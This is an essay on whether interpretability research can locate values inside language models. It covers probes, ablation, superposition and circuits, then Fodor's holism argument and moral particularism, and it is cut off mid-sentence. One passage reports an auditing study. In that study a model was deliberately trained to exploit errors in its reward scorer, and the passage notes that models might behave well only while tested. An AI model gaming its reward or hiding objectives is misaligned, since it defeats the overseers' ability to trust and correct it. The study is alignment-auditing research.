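# Can interpretability locate values in neural networks if value judgments are holistic?

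## What it means to locate something in a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers look for the parts of a network that matter to some behaviour and try to work out what each part does. Most of the networks they study are language models, which take in text and estimate what comes next. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) starts from a simple case. After the words "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a model may give "justified" a higher probability than "wrong", or the reverse. The question is whether researchers can locate what inside the model makes one answer more probable, and any values behind it.

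Philosophers call a judgment holistic when almost anything could bear on it. Whether it is wrong to steal medicine for a child, for example, may depend on whether another child needed it, whether the chemist would have given it away, or whether the thief had promised never to steal again. Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 that this kind of thinking has no separate parts for a science to find. If the same is true of neural networks, a search for values inside them should fail. Whether it does fail depends a good deal on what counts as finding a value.

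### How a transformer arrives at an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state.

Attention heads and neurons update the hidden state. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "morally" comes to contain information about stealing and about the child. Neurons, grouped in a block in each layer, process each token separately. A neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the hidden state, then adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number back into the hidden state. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) bases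 its whole method on this fact.

Layers add to the hidden state and never overwrite it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as a running sum:

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here r(i) is the hidden state after layer i, a(i) is what the attention heads of that layer contribute, and m(i) is what its neurons contribute. Because each layer adds its contributions to the hidden state, a head in the third layer can affect a neuron in the twentieth directly. At the end, the model turns the hidden state of the last token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The score of "wrong" minus the score of "justified" is a measure of the model's verdict, and an experimenter can track this number while changing parts of the model.

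### Reading a network and interfering with it

The least invasive tool is the probe. A researcher collects hidden states from many sentences, labels each sentence (theft or no theft, for example), and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the hidden state alone. If the classifier only takes a weighted sum, its weights form a vector, or direction, in the space of hidden states. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the network uses it. For example, a hidden state probably encodes that a sentence mentions medicine even when this has no effect on the verdict. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore advise researchers to treat probes only as a source of hypotheses.

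Researchers have to intervene on a network to learn what causes its answers. In ablation, they replace a component's output with zero or with its average over many inputs, then measure how much the answer changes. The average is usually safer, since a zero can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. A large change shows that the rest of the network depended on the original output. A small change is harder to interpret, because some networks have backup components that compensate when the usual ones are ablated.

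Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on "The capital of France is", runs it again on "The capital of Italy is", and copies the activity of one component from the Italian run into the French one. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. It need not carry what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city, and Sharkey and colleagues note that patching cannot reveal this shared information. This matters for moral judgment because two sentences that differ only in whether someone comforts or mocks a crying child both call for an assessment of conduct. A patch between them will show what separates the kind act from the cruel one but may miss what makes the model assess conduct at all.

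In steering, the experimenter adds a direction to the model's hidden states and observes what the model then writes. If the replies become more honest, the direction can influence honesty, but the model's honest replies may not normally depend on it.

### A quantity spread over two neurons

A toy case shows why the choice of what to read or remove matters so much. Take a layer with only two neurons, and suppose that training has left it storing one quantity, the harm that an act does, along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A harm of 5 then produces the activations 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. Neither neuron holds a 5. But anyone who knows the direction can multiply each activation by the matching entry and add the results:

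0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 1.8 + 3.2 = 5

This operation is a projection. It returns exactly the stored number because the direction has length one (0.36 + 0.64 = 1).

The layer can also store a second quantity, the politeness of the wording, along (−0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to the first direction. With a harm of 5 and a politeness of 10, the activations are 3 − 8 = −5 and 4 + 6 = 10. The first neuron is now misleading on its own, because its activation has fallen from 3 to −5 while the harm is still 5. The projection onto the first direction still gives the correct harm, −3 + 8 = 5.

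Ablation shows the same contrast. Setting the first neuron to zero leaves (0, 10), which gives readings of 8 for harm and 6 for politeness, both wrong. Removing the harm direction instead, by subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8), leaves (−8, 6), which gives readings of 0 for harm and still 10 for politeness. An experimenter can remove harm without changing anything else because it has an exact location, even though it is spread across both neurons. An argument that values have no location therefore has to rule out directions as well as neurons.

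### More features than neurons

Two neurons allow only two directions at right angles to each other, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to store several features (quantities like harm or politeness) in fewer dimensions than features. When each feature was rarely active, the networks stored more features than would fit at right angles, which is called superposition. In one case, five features shared two dimensions, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 adds about 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour. This interference causes errors mainly when several features are active at once, which is rare. Most things that a language model has to represent are also absent from most sentences, so superposition may be useful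 in language models too.

Superposition would explain why a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) cites a neuron in an image model that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and concludes that neurons are the wrong units to study. It instead uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network meant to undo the superposition. The first half of the autoencoder turns a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The second half rebuilds the hidden state as a sum of learned vectors, each multiplied by its number from the list. Training favours accurate rebuilding with few vectors at a time. If the hidden state is a sum of a few vectors from a large set, the learned vectors should come to line up with the vectors in that set. Researchers then read the passages in which a learned vector is most active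 and give it a label such as "honesty", which may be wrong.

Autoencoders never rebuild hidden states perfectly. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced hidden states in GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million vectors, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the text it was trained on. Autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, whereas those trained on chat conversations had one. Failing to find a feature for a value in this way is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the value.

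In the autumn of 2026, two papers challenged the case against using neurons as units of analysis. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers had misread the classic examples of superposition, and estimated that about 90% of neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in a related model and found that its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026) soon replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* with a similar test on 23 models, which found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

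Both camps could be right, since each neuron may have a single function even if many neurons share that function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found roughly this for facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represent something related to that fact.

### Four senses of "located"

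Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* adopts a definition from the philosophy of biology, in which localizing a function means assigning it to the particular part of a system that supposedly carries it out. This definition is hard to apply to a neural network because it is unclear what counts as a part.

Locating something in a neural network can mean finding a component, a direction or a circuit. Honesty has a location in the first sense if a particular head, neuron or layer is the one that handles it. A direction is a line through the space of hidden states, and every neuron may contribute to it, as with harm in the two-neuron layer. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out a task. Its components divide the work, so no single component need perform the task itself.

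The remaining sense of "locate" concerns weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model runs. A value is located in the weights if someone can change that value alone by altering a portion of them. This sense is stricter than the others because hidden states last for only one run, whereas a change in the weights affects every later run, including those in which nobody had honesty in mind. Locating a value in one sense also does not guarantee locating it in another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) cites earlier evidence that knowing which components are causally involved in a behaviour does not straightforwardly tell an editor which weights to change.

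### Testing a claimed location

Suppose someone claims that a model forms its moral verdicts in ten attention heads. A natural first test is whether the heads are necessary, in which case removing them should make the verdicts worse. Researchers differ on how much damage they require. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of how models match verbs to their subjects, counts a component as necessary only if ablating it nearly eliminates the model's preference for the correct verb. Li and Subramani require less damage, but they compare it with the damage from removing an equally large random set of components, since removing components makes a network worse at most things.

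Liga and colleagues removed ten attention heads from a model and measured how far its answers still separated acceptable from unacceptable conduct in 400 short scenarios. The difference shrank by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% when ten randomly chosen heads were removed. The ten heads are necessary in the sense that removing them reduces the difference far more than removing random heads does, but not in the stricter sense that the difference disappears without them, since more than 60% of it remained.

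Sufficiency turns the experiment round. The researcher keeps the proposed circuit, replaces everything else with its average activity, and checks whether the behaviour persists. Arora and colleagues score the result as

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

where each term is the model's preference for the right answer under that condition, and "nothing" means that averages have replaced every part. If the whole model prefers the right verb by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.6, and the fully averaged network by 0, the faithfulness is 0.9. For matching verbs to subjects in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons out of several hundred thousand came close to a perfect score.

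A part can pass both tests and still not be the seat of moral judgment, because every other task needs it too. The test of specificity measures whether a part matters more for one task than for others, and claimed locations often do badly on it. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. They then compared how much each task suffered when they disabled its own circuit and when they disabled the other five. When the circuits consisted of heads and whole blocks of neurons, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the others. When they consisted of single neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. However, those neurons varied from one example of a task to the next. The ones that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared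 with 89% for the larger components. Whether a network's parts appear general-purpose or specialized can therefore depend on the size of the parts examined, and a claim that a value has or lacks a location means little unless that size is specified.

All three tests need controls for chance findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper points out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. A good experimenter therefore runs the same search on an untrained network and tests the original finding on new examples.

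### Verdicts, standing values and goals

A search for values in a network needs to specify what it is looking for as carefully as where it looks. A verdict is a judgment on one case, such as that stealing the medicine was wrong. A standing value is a lasting tendency to give weight to something, such as honesty, across many cases. A goal is an outcome that a system selects its actions to bring about. A system can have one of these without the others. For example, a model may condemn lying whenever someone asks about it and still tell users what they want to hear. Such a model would give the right verdicts on honesty but have little of the standing value. A program that plays chess to win has a goal but makes no verdicts.

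The question of location may have different answers for a verdict, the weight given to a value, and a goal. The verdict on the medicine may depend on everything the model has registered about the case, and so involve many components. The weight the model gives to honesty may stay much the same from case to case and lie along one direction. A goal affects how actions change when circumstances change. To find one, a researcher would look for something that stays fixed while the plans around it vary, but a network could act as if it had a goal without containing anything fixed in this way.

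People who audit AI systems care mostly about a model's standing values and goals, because these affect what it will do in situations that nobody has tried. Testing alone cannot settle what it will do, because there are, as Kästner and Crook observe, far too many possible inputs to cover. Their example is CLIP, an image model that mistook an apple for a phone once someone had stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests did not predict this error, but researchers could explain it after they found neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words. A model might also behave well only while being tested. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes an experiment on whether an audit could catch something of this kind. Anthropic researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, then had four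 teams who did not know this investigate the model. An auditor who could find such an objective among the model's parts would not have to wait for the model to act on it.

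## Fodor's argument that thinking has no separate parts

An auditor can find an objective among a model's parts only if something among those parts corresponds to it. Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that human thinking has no such parts. He held that perception and language depend on specialised systems that scientists can study one at a time, whereas forming beliefs and solving problems depend on something far less orderly. He expected scientists to make little progress with the latter. Fodor was writing about people, but his reasons concern how information flows through a system and have little to do with neurons, so they should apply to any artificial network that reaches its conclusions in the same way.

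### Modules and encapsulation

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. One line still looks longer to a person even if she has just measured both and wants the illusion to stop. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1985) concluded that at least some of what people know and want has no influence on what they see.

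Fodor called a system informationally encapsulated if it can use only its current input and a limited store of its own information. The blink reflex is an extreme case. A man will blink when his oldest friend's finger comes at his face, even if he is certain the friend would never poke him in the eye. Vision is more complex than a reflex. It needs background information to infer the layout of a room from an image that many different layouts could have produced. Many psychologists had concluded that vision can draw on everything a person knows. Fodor replied that a system can need some background information without having access to all of it. Illusions persist even when people know they are illusions, and he took this as evidence that vision works this way.

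A module, in Fodor's sense, is a specialised system with this kind of restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine features that he associated with modules, including speed, automatic operation, a fixed place in the brain and characteristic ways of breaking down. Encapsulation is the most important of the nine and helps to explain several others, such as speed, because a system with little information to consult can be fast. A module need not have all nine features, and Fodor allowed that modularity comes in degrees (p. 37).

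Domain specificity, another of the nine features, is easy to confuse with encapsulation. Domain specificity concerns which questions a system answers, while encapsulation concerns what information it uses to answer them (pp. 103–104). A system that judged only right and wrong but drew on everything its owner knew about medicine, chemists and promises would be domain specific without being encapsulated. The reverse is also possible, as in a system that answered questions on any subject from a single page of notes. Researchers could therefore find components in a language model that handle only moral questions, even if moral judgment in that model were as open-ended as Fodor thought belief was.

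### Why no module could settle what to believe

Fodor's "central systems" take in the results of perception, compare them with memory and settle what a person believes. He argued that settling what to believe is isotropic and Quinean, two properties defined below, and that an encapsulated system cannot carry out a process with those properties. Since modules are encapsulated, he concluded that central systems are not modules.

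A process is isotropic if any known fact may turn out to be relevant to any conclusion. Fodor took the idea from science, where in principle "our botany constrains our astronomy" if anyone can find the connection (p. 105). In one such case, nineteenth-century physicists, who did not know about nuclear reactions, calculated that the sun was too young for natural selection to have had enough time, so a fact about how stars burn was relevant to the history of animals. Fodor reasoned that the world is a single system of causes and that nobody knows in advance how its parts connect, so a scientist who ruled out some class of facts from the start might rule out the one that mattered. He thought the purest case was reasoning by analogy, as when physicists used the solar system as a model of the atom (p. 107).

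The word "Quinean" (Fodor writes "Quineian") comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A process is Quinean if its conclusions depend on properties of a whole system of beliefs, such as its simplicity. Two theories in astrophysics might make all the same predictions, about algae as well as about stars, and one could still deserve more confidence because it fits into a simpler overall picture (pp. 107–108). How simple a conclusion is, in this sense, depends on what else is believed. If a detective already believes that the gardener had a key, it is simple to conclude that the gardener stole the silver. The same conclusion is less simple if she would also have to suppose a copied key, a false alibi and an accomplice. This dependence on how all her beliefs fit together is different from isotropy, which means that a single remote fact might change her mind.

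Both definitions describe scientific reasoning, but Fodor needed a claim about ordinary thought, so he drew an analogy between the two. People form most of their beliefs unconsciously, so psychologists have little direct evidence of how they do it, but scientists argue in the open. In his later summary, Fodor described scientific discovery as ordinary thinking on a larger scale. Someone working out why a friend is late also goes beyond the evidence, and anything from the weather to a half-remembered quarrel could help. The analogy is suggestive, but it isn't direct evidence about everyday thinking. For that, Fodor turned to the difficulties people had when trying to program robots.

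### The robot that telephones Mary

Fodor imagined a robot told to telephone Mary and ask whether she will be late for dinner (pp. 112–117). It looks up her number and starts to dial. Among other things, dialling makes the line busy, moves the robot's fingers and stops the dial tone, so the robot must revise some of its beliefs. One belief it could check is Mary's number, so it stops dialling and consults the directory again. When it starts to dial again, it has the same reason to check, so it never makes the call.

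A rule that dialling does not change telephone numbers would not solve the problem, because a robot that has just called the telephone company to cancel Mary's line should reconsider her number. Whether an action affects a belief depends on the circumstances, and Fodor argued that no fixed list could cover them all. New information does not indicate which old beliefs it affects. The robot also cannot recheck only its most recent beliefs, or only those about telephones, since the relevant belief may be an older one about something else.

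This is Fodor's version of the frame problem, which began as a narrower puzzle in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the puzzle with two rules, that painting an object changes its colour and that moving an object changes its position. If a program paints a block blue and then moves it to the garden, it cannot deduce from these rules that the block is still blue, because neither rules out that moving an object also changes its colour. A programmer could add a rule for each property that each action leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require almost 100,000 rules. Logicians have since found workable ways to make a program assume that things stay as they are unless it has evidence to the contrary. This more or less solves the logical puzzle, but Fodor's problem remains because the robot still has to recognise which things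 its action has changed.

Fast computer search solves only part of the problem Fodor raises. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second without examining every page, so a process need not be encapsulated to be fast. But someone had to type in "banana" and "mandolin". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this leaves unexplained how a system could work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant to its task. Appealing to rules of thumb has a similar weakness. People do miss consequences of what they know, and a robot that made human mistakes would be good enough, but its designer would still need to explain how the rules select the right information as often as they do.

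Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, conceded that their theory of how people select relevant information does not solve the problem as Fodor defined it. They thought the worries behind his definition merit an answer, but that nobody should take the definition itself too seriously. The definition also assumes that a mind stores its beliefs as something like sentences and must choose which to revise. Some philosophers argue that the problem arises for neural networks too, but a language model has no list of sentences to go through. A current model with access to a telephone would normally just make the call. So machines can select relevant information well enough to act, at least in many everyday cases. Because the model learned this ability in training instead of following rules a programmer wrote, its success does not explain how it selects that information,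 and Fodor's pessimism was mainly about explaining this.

### From isotropic thought to diffuse anatomy

Fodor then extended the argument from information to anatomy, and this is the step that bears on a search inside neural networks. Suppose one system in a brain, B, only ever needs information from another system, A. A permanent connection from A to B is then a sensible design, and an anatomist who traces it will learn something about what B does. In general, Fodor reasoned, lasting restrictions on the flow of information should show up as lasting structure (pp. 117–118).

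In an isotropic process, by contrast, any subsystem may need information from any other at any time, so permanent connections between particular pairs would be of little use. Fodor therefore expected the wiring to be diffuse. In the extreme case, a random network in which everything connects to everything else, directly or through intermediates, would work as well as any other. The important connections would be temporary, forming and dissolving as the task requires. An anatomist would then find little stable correspondence between the parts of the brain and their functions. The psychologist Karl Lashley had used the word "equipotentiality" for the ability of one region of brain tissue to do the work of another.

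Fodor thought that the human brain fitted this description (pp. 118–119). Neurologists could point to areas for vision and for language, but in much of the rest of the cortex the connections seemed to run in every direction. Later evidence suggests that the areas for perception and language are less specialised than they first appeared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that an area once thought to be dedicated to faces also responds when people look at cars and birds, and that Broca's area, long associated with speech, has a role in recognising actions. Brain imaging generally suggests that even perception depends on overlapping networks. If so, diffuse connections are not unique to thinking, and we can infer little from them about whether the process in a region is isotropic.

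Fodor also worded this step cautiously, claiming only that diffuse wiring goes naturally with isotropic thought, not that isotropic thought requires it. The philosopher Ron McClamrock disputed even this weaker claim in *Holism Without Tears*.

Fodor proposed, with some irony, a "First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science", according to which the more global (isotropic or Quinean) a mental process is, "the less anybody understands it" (p. 107). He predicted that, with anything like the theories of the time, scientists would probably understand little of the mind beyond its modules (p. 126). One reason was that, if the anatomy were diffuse, brain researchers would have no parts to match to functions.

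Fodor put more weight on the point that scientists make progress when they can isolate a fairly simple subsystem that behaves on its own much as it does in place (p. 128). Modules meet this condition because they depend on little outside themselves, but isolating a process that may call on anything cuts it off from information it would have used. The sufficiency test for circuits relies on the same condition, since it checks whether a circuit works without the rest of its network. If moral judgment in a language model were global in Fodor's sense, a small circuit might pass this test on simple examples but fail when a verdict depended on an unexpected detail.

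Psychologists kept studying reasoning and decision making despite the prediction, but much of the research that the book inspired was about the modules, as Murphy (2019) noted in *On Fodor's First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science*. The claims about central systems received less scrutiny, although the First Law depends on them.

### Is everyday belief isotropic?

Fodor's argument fails at its first step if ordinary belief is not much like science. Fuller and Samuels (2014), in *Scientific Inference and Ordinary Cognition*, argued that Fodor ran together several different claims about the holism of scientific inference. "Botany may bear on astronomy" can be read as advice to scientists never to dismiss evidence because of where it comes from, or as a description of what thousands of specialists achieve together over a century, sharing results through journals and conferences. Neither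 claim implies that one person deciding whether to take an umbrella draws on everything she knows.

Chow (2016), in *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference*, defended Fodor's analogy between everyday thinking and science and argued that its critics had missed some of his subtleties, but concluded that the two resemble each other in a somewhat different way from the one Fodor described. *Contra Isotropy*, a dissertation, went further and attacked the picture of the universe as a single connected causal system, arguing that it conflicts with how ordinary people and scientists decide, often successfully, what is relevant. For example, an astronomer can reasonably ignore botany journals.

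Fodor has a good answer to part of this. He claimed that any fact could become relevant, and people who ignore most facts most of the time may still be able to use any of them when needed. Someone who never thinks about her neighbour's holiday while choosing a train will think about it if she learns that he drives the train. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the argument does not need everyday belief to be as global as science, only relatively global, which is hard to deny. But this weaker premise supports only a weaker conclusion. If belief is only relatively global, then the systems behind it are only relatively unlike modules, and their anatomy should be only relatively diffuse, so they could still have many stable parts.

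### Connected beliefs that are cheap to update

Fodor also worried that if everything bears on everything, working out what to believe will take too long. For example, 30 propositions that are each either true or false have 2³⁰ possible combinations, or slightly more than a billion. A reasoner who stored a separate probability for every combination would have to revise them all after each new observation.

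A Bayesian network avoids much of this work. It represents propositions as points and draws arrows between those that depend on each other directly. Suppose the 30 propositions form a chain, in which each depends directly only on the one before. The first needs two probabilities, one for true and one for false. Each of the other 29 needs four, two for when the one before is true and two for when it is false. The total is 2 + 29 × 4 = 118 numbers instead of a billion. Evidence about any proposition can still change the probability of every other, because its effect passes along the chain, and the updates are easy to compute.

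The amount of computation that exact reasoning takes in such a network depends on the size of its largest clique, a set of points that all connect directly to one another once some standard extra links are added. In a chain, the largest clique has two members. If human knowledge were one enormous clique, Fodor's worry would be justified. Bertolero and Griffiths (2014), in *Is Holism A Problem For Inductive Inference?*, investigated this using ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts contributed by volunteers, such as "eating is motivated by survival". They kept the facts that other volunteers had rated highly, which gave a network of 25,561 concepts and 33,768 links. They then simulated learning by starting from a small piece of the network and adding concepts or links at random. The largest clique at first grew in step with the number of concepts, and then more slowly.

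The network also fell into clusters. Bertolero and Griffiths measured this with a score called Q, the share of links that stay within a cluster minus the share expected if the links were random. They found a Q of 0.79, which is the score a network would get if 90% of its links stayed within clusters and chance alone would keep 11% there. Other networks with known clusters, such as metabolism and the web, typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Knowledge in this network is connected throughout but still divides into groups, so they concluded that a system can lack encapsulation and still be taken apart.

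The result weakens the claim that holistic reasoning must be intractable, but does not refute it, because the largest clique can grow slowly and still be too large. If it grew only as the square root of the number of concepts, 10,000 concepts would still give a clique of 100, and 2¹⁰⁰ combinations are far too many for any computer. Bertolero and Griffiths acknowledge that the largest clique in their network is still big enough to be a serious obstacle. The data are a deeper problem, because volunteers wrote down connections that people already find obvious, and the ratings removed many of the rest. Fodor's point concerned connections that nobody has yet thought of, so the network would look sparse even if those connections were everywhere.

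### Simplicity, and thought built from modules

The Bayesian reply deals mainly with isotropy, but Fodor's later work put more emphasis on properties like simplicity. He reasoned that a computer operates on the form of its symbols, and the form of a sentence does not determine how much it would simplify a plan. The same sentence, "Take the umbrella," simplifies one trip and complicates another. In *Yes, it does*, Schneider (2007) argued that such properties are not a problem for the view that the mind is a computer. Her position is plausible because a program can take an entire plan as input, add the sentence, and compare the number of steps before and after. The sentence has the same form in both plans, but the plans differ in form, and the program can detect that difference. If the program had to examine everything a person believes, it would be slow, and the difficulty would again be finding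 the relevant beliefs. Schneider accepted that relevance is a serious research topic but denied that it justifies Fodor's pessimism.

Peter Carruthers, a philosopher who thinks the whole mind consists of modules, tried to show how they could produce flexible thought. In *On Fodor's Problem* (2003), he suggested that sentences of natural language combine the outputs of several modules, so a single thought can include information about people from one module and about places from another. In his account, a further component produces new sentences as suppositions, and the mind chooses among them by the same principles people use to interpret speech and decide whom to believe. Each component has a limited job, and the range of thought comes from using them together repeatedly.

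Carruthers later relaxed the definition of a module as well, allowing a module to use some information from outside itself but not all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a change of subject, because such systems are not encapsulated in Fodor's sense and his original conclusion about them stands. That is correct about Fodor, but for someone who wants to find values in a network, a part that does one stable job with information from many sources would still be useful to find, whether or not it counts as a module.

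### How values come into the argument

Fodor's case is almost entirely about belief. He briefly discusses values as "utilities", which measure how much someone wants an outcome. He argued that perception must work without utilities, since people who saw what they wished to see would not live long. But nobody could act on what they saw unless perception and utilities were combined somewhere, and Fodor remarked that decision theory is in effect a model of how the two combine (pp. 102–103). In his later summary, he gave the example of a chess player, whose move depends on what he believes about the position and his opponent, and also on whether he is trying to win, trying to lose or only fooling around.

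Decision theory scores an act by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a mother is deciding whether to steal medicine for her child or ask the chemist for it. The child's recovery has a utility of 10 for her, and stealing has a utility of −3. She thinks the child has a 90% chance of recovery if she steals the medicine and a 20% chance if she asks, because the chemist will probably refuse. Stealing scores 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6, and asking scores 0.2 × 10 = 2. Then a neighbour mentions that the chemist gave medicine to another family last week. The mother now puts the chance of recovery after asking at 80%, so asking scores 8 and becomes the better choice.

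A stray remark about another family reversed her decision, as isotropy would lead one to expect, but the utilities of 10 and −3 stayed the same. Only her beliefs about what would happen were open to influence from anything she might learn. On this model, verdicts and choices could be completely holistic while the values behind them remained a short list of fixed numbers, which a researcher might hope to find. People and language models may not store their values this way, but the example shows that holism about belief is not enough to establish holism about values.

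Applying Fodor's argument to values therefore requires extending it. One way is to treat a moral verdict as a belief. If judging that a theft was wrong is just believing something about it, then whatever holds for belief in general holds for the verdict, though not necessarily for the values that led to it. A more ambitious way is to deny that the −3 is fixed and argue that how much a theft counts against an act, or whether it counts at all, depends on the rest of the case.

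## In what senses value judgments are holistic

People make four different claims when they call value judgments holistic. One is that theft may count against an act in one case but not in another. To see how the four differ, suppose Anna promised to drive a friend to the airport and then stayed in bed.

Value judgments may be holistic in the sense that any known fact could turn out to matter to a verdict. This claim extends Fodor's idea of isotropy from belief to value. For example, whether someone did wrong by failing to arrive might depend on a volcano in Iceland, because a cloud of ash could have grounded her flight.

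Suppose Anna promised a friend that she would drive, but only because the friend threatened her. Her promise might then be no reason to drive. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy calls this the holism of reasons, meaning that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all.

Anna may also think she did nothing wrong until she remembers how harshly she judged her brother for letting down a friend. If the memory should change her mind, a verdict depends on how well it fits a person's other judgments. This is the counterpart of Fodor's claim that belief is Quinean.

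An onlooker sees only that Anna stayed in bed. Anna may care little about promises, or she may care a great deal and believe that the airline had cancelled the flight. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that we are always in this position with other people, and that we can't work out what a person values without also working out what she believes.

### Any fact may matter to a verdict

Verdicts depend on what people did and what the consequences were, so if beliefs about these things are isotropic, verdicts will be too. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, describe someone who learns that an act breaks a promise and judges the act wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and judges the act right. Later she learns that many more people died as a result, and returns to her original verdict. It is hard to see what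 could rule out a further fact that would change her verdict again.

However, fixed weights can produce this sequence. If the broken promise counts for −1, each life counts for 10 and five people died, the total goes from −1 to 9 and then to −41. Similarly, a neighbour's remark reversed the mother's decision to steal the medicine without changing her utilities. Openness to new facts therefore doesn't show that reasons vary in Dancy's sense.

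The best reply to isotropy is that all the open-ended thinking happens before moral judgment begins. A talk published by the online magazine Edge describes this view, on which people first work out the facts about what someone is doing, intending and causing, and only then judge whether it is right or wrong. The moral step would then be a small, separate part of thought, and Anna's knowledge of volcanoes would contribute only the fact that her friend didn't need a lift.

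John Mikhail, a legal scholar, worked out a detailed theory of this step in *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011). Speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, although few can state the rule it breaks. Mikhail proposed that people judge actions in a similar way, using an unconscious moral grammar. Given a story, they work out the order of events, what caused what, who was harmed, and whether the agent intended the harm or only foresaw it. They then apply a few rules. One forbids touching people harmfully without their consent. Another, the principle of double effect, can permit harm as a side effect of doing greater good, but not as the means to it.

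In 2007, Hauser, Cushman, Mikhail and colleagues tested judgments of this kind with stories about a runaway train that is about to kill five people. About 85% of participants thought it permissible to turn the train onto a side track where it would kill one person, but only 12% thought it permissible to push a man in front of the train to stop it. Most participants who judged two such cases differently could not adequately justify the difference, as we would expect if they were following a rule they had never put into words.

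The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel described a different sign of specialisation in *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983). Young children tend to say that calling a teacher by her first name would be fine if the school had no rule against it, but that hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. They seem to separate moral rules from conventional ones before anyone could have taught them the theory. Adults do not always separate the two, though. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), Kelly, Stich and colleagues asked people about an officer on a cargo ship who whips a sailor for being drunk when he should have been on watch. Many more people accepted the whipping when the story was set three hundred years ago, when it was normal practice, than when it was set today.

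Evidence also suggests that moral judgment affects the factual stage that is supposed to come before it. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme and does not care about its side effect on the environment. Although the chairman's attitude was the same in both versions of the story, 82% said that he had harmed the environment intentionally when the side effect was harmful, and only 23% said that he had helped it intentionally when the side effect was beneficial. Small changes in wording also affect moral judgments. People are reluctant to "forbid" things that they will readily "not allow", and *Wording effects in moral judgments* warns that some effects of this kind would undermine the search for a moral faculty.

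Even if Mikhail is right, a moral grammar would be domain specific but not necessarily encapsulated. A person has to know something about trains and bodies to see that the man on the bridge is a means of stopping the train. A specialised last step would confine the open-endedness to earlier steps, but the verdict could still depend on anything the person knows.

### Reasons that change sign

Dancy's holism concerns the reasons themselves. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, begins with an example about belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you think you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. It is no longer even a weak, outweighed reason to believe it is red.

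Reasons for action can work the same way. A law against something is usually a reason not to do it, but if the law interferes in private life, it can be a reason to do it in protest. Dancy sees no basis for treating moral reasons as an exception, especially since nobody can say with confidence which reasons are moral.

Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, gives a moral example. The pleasure that an act brings someone is usually a reason in its favour, but when Tyler tortures a cat for fun, his pleasure seems to count against what he does. A short formula can represent this:

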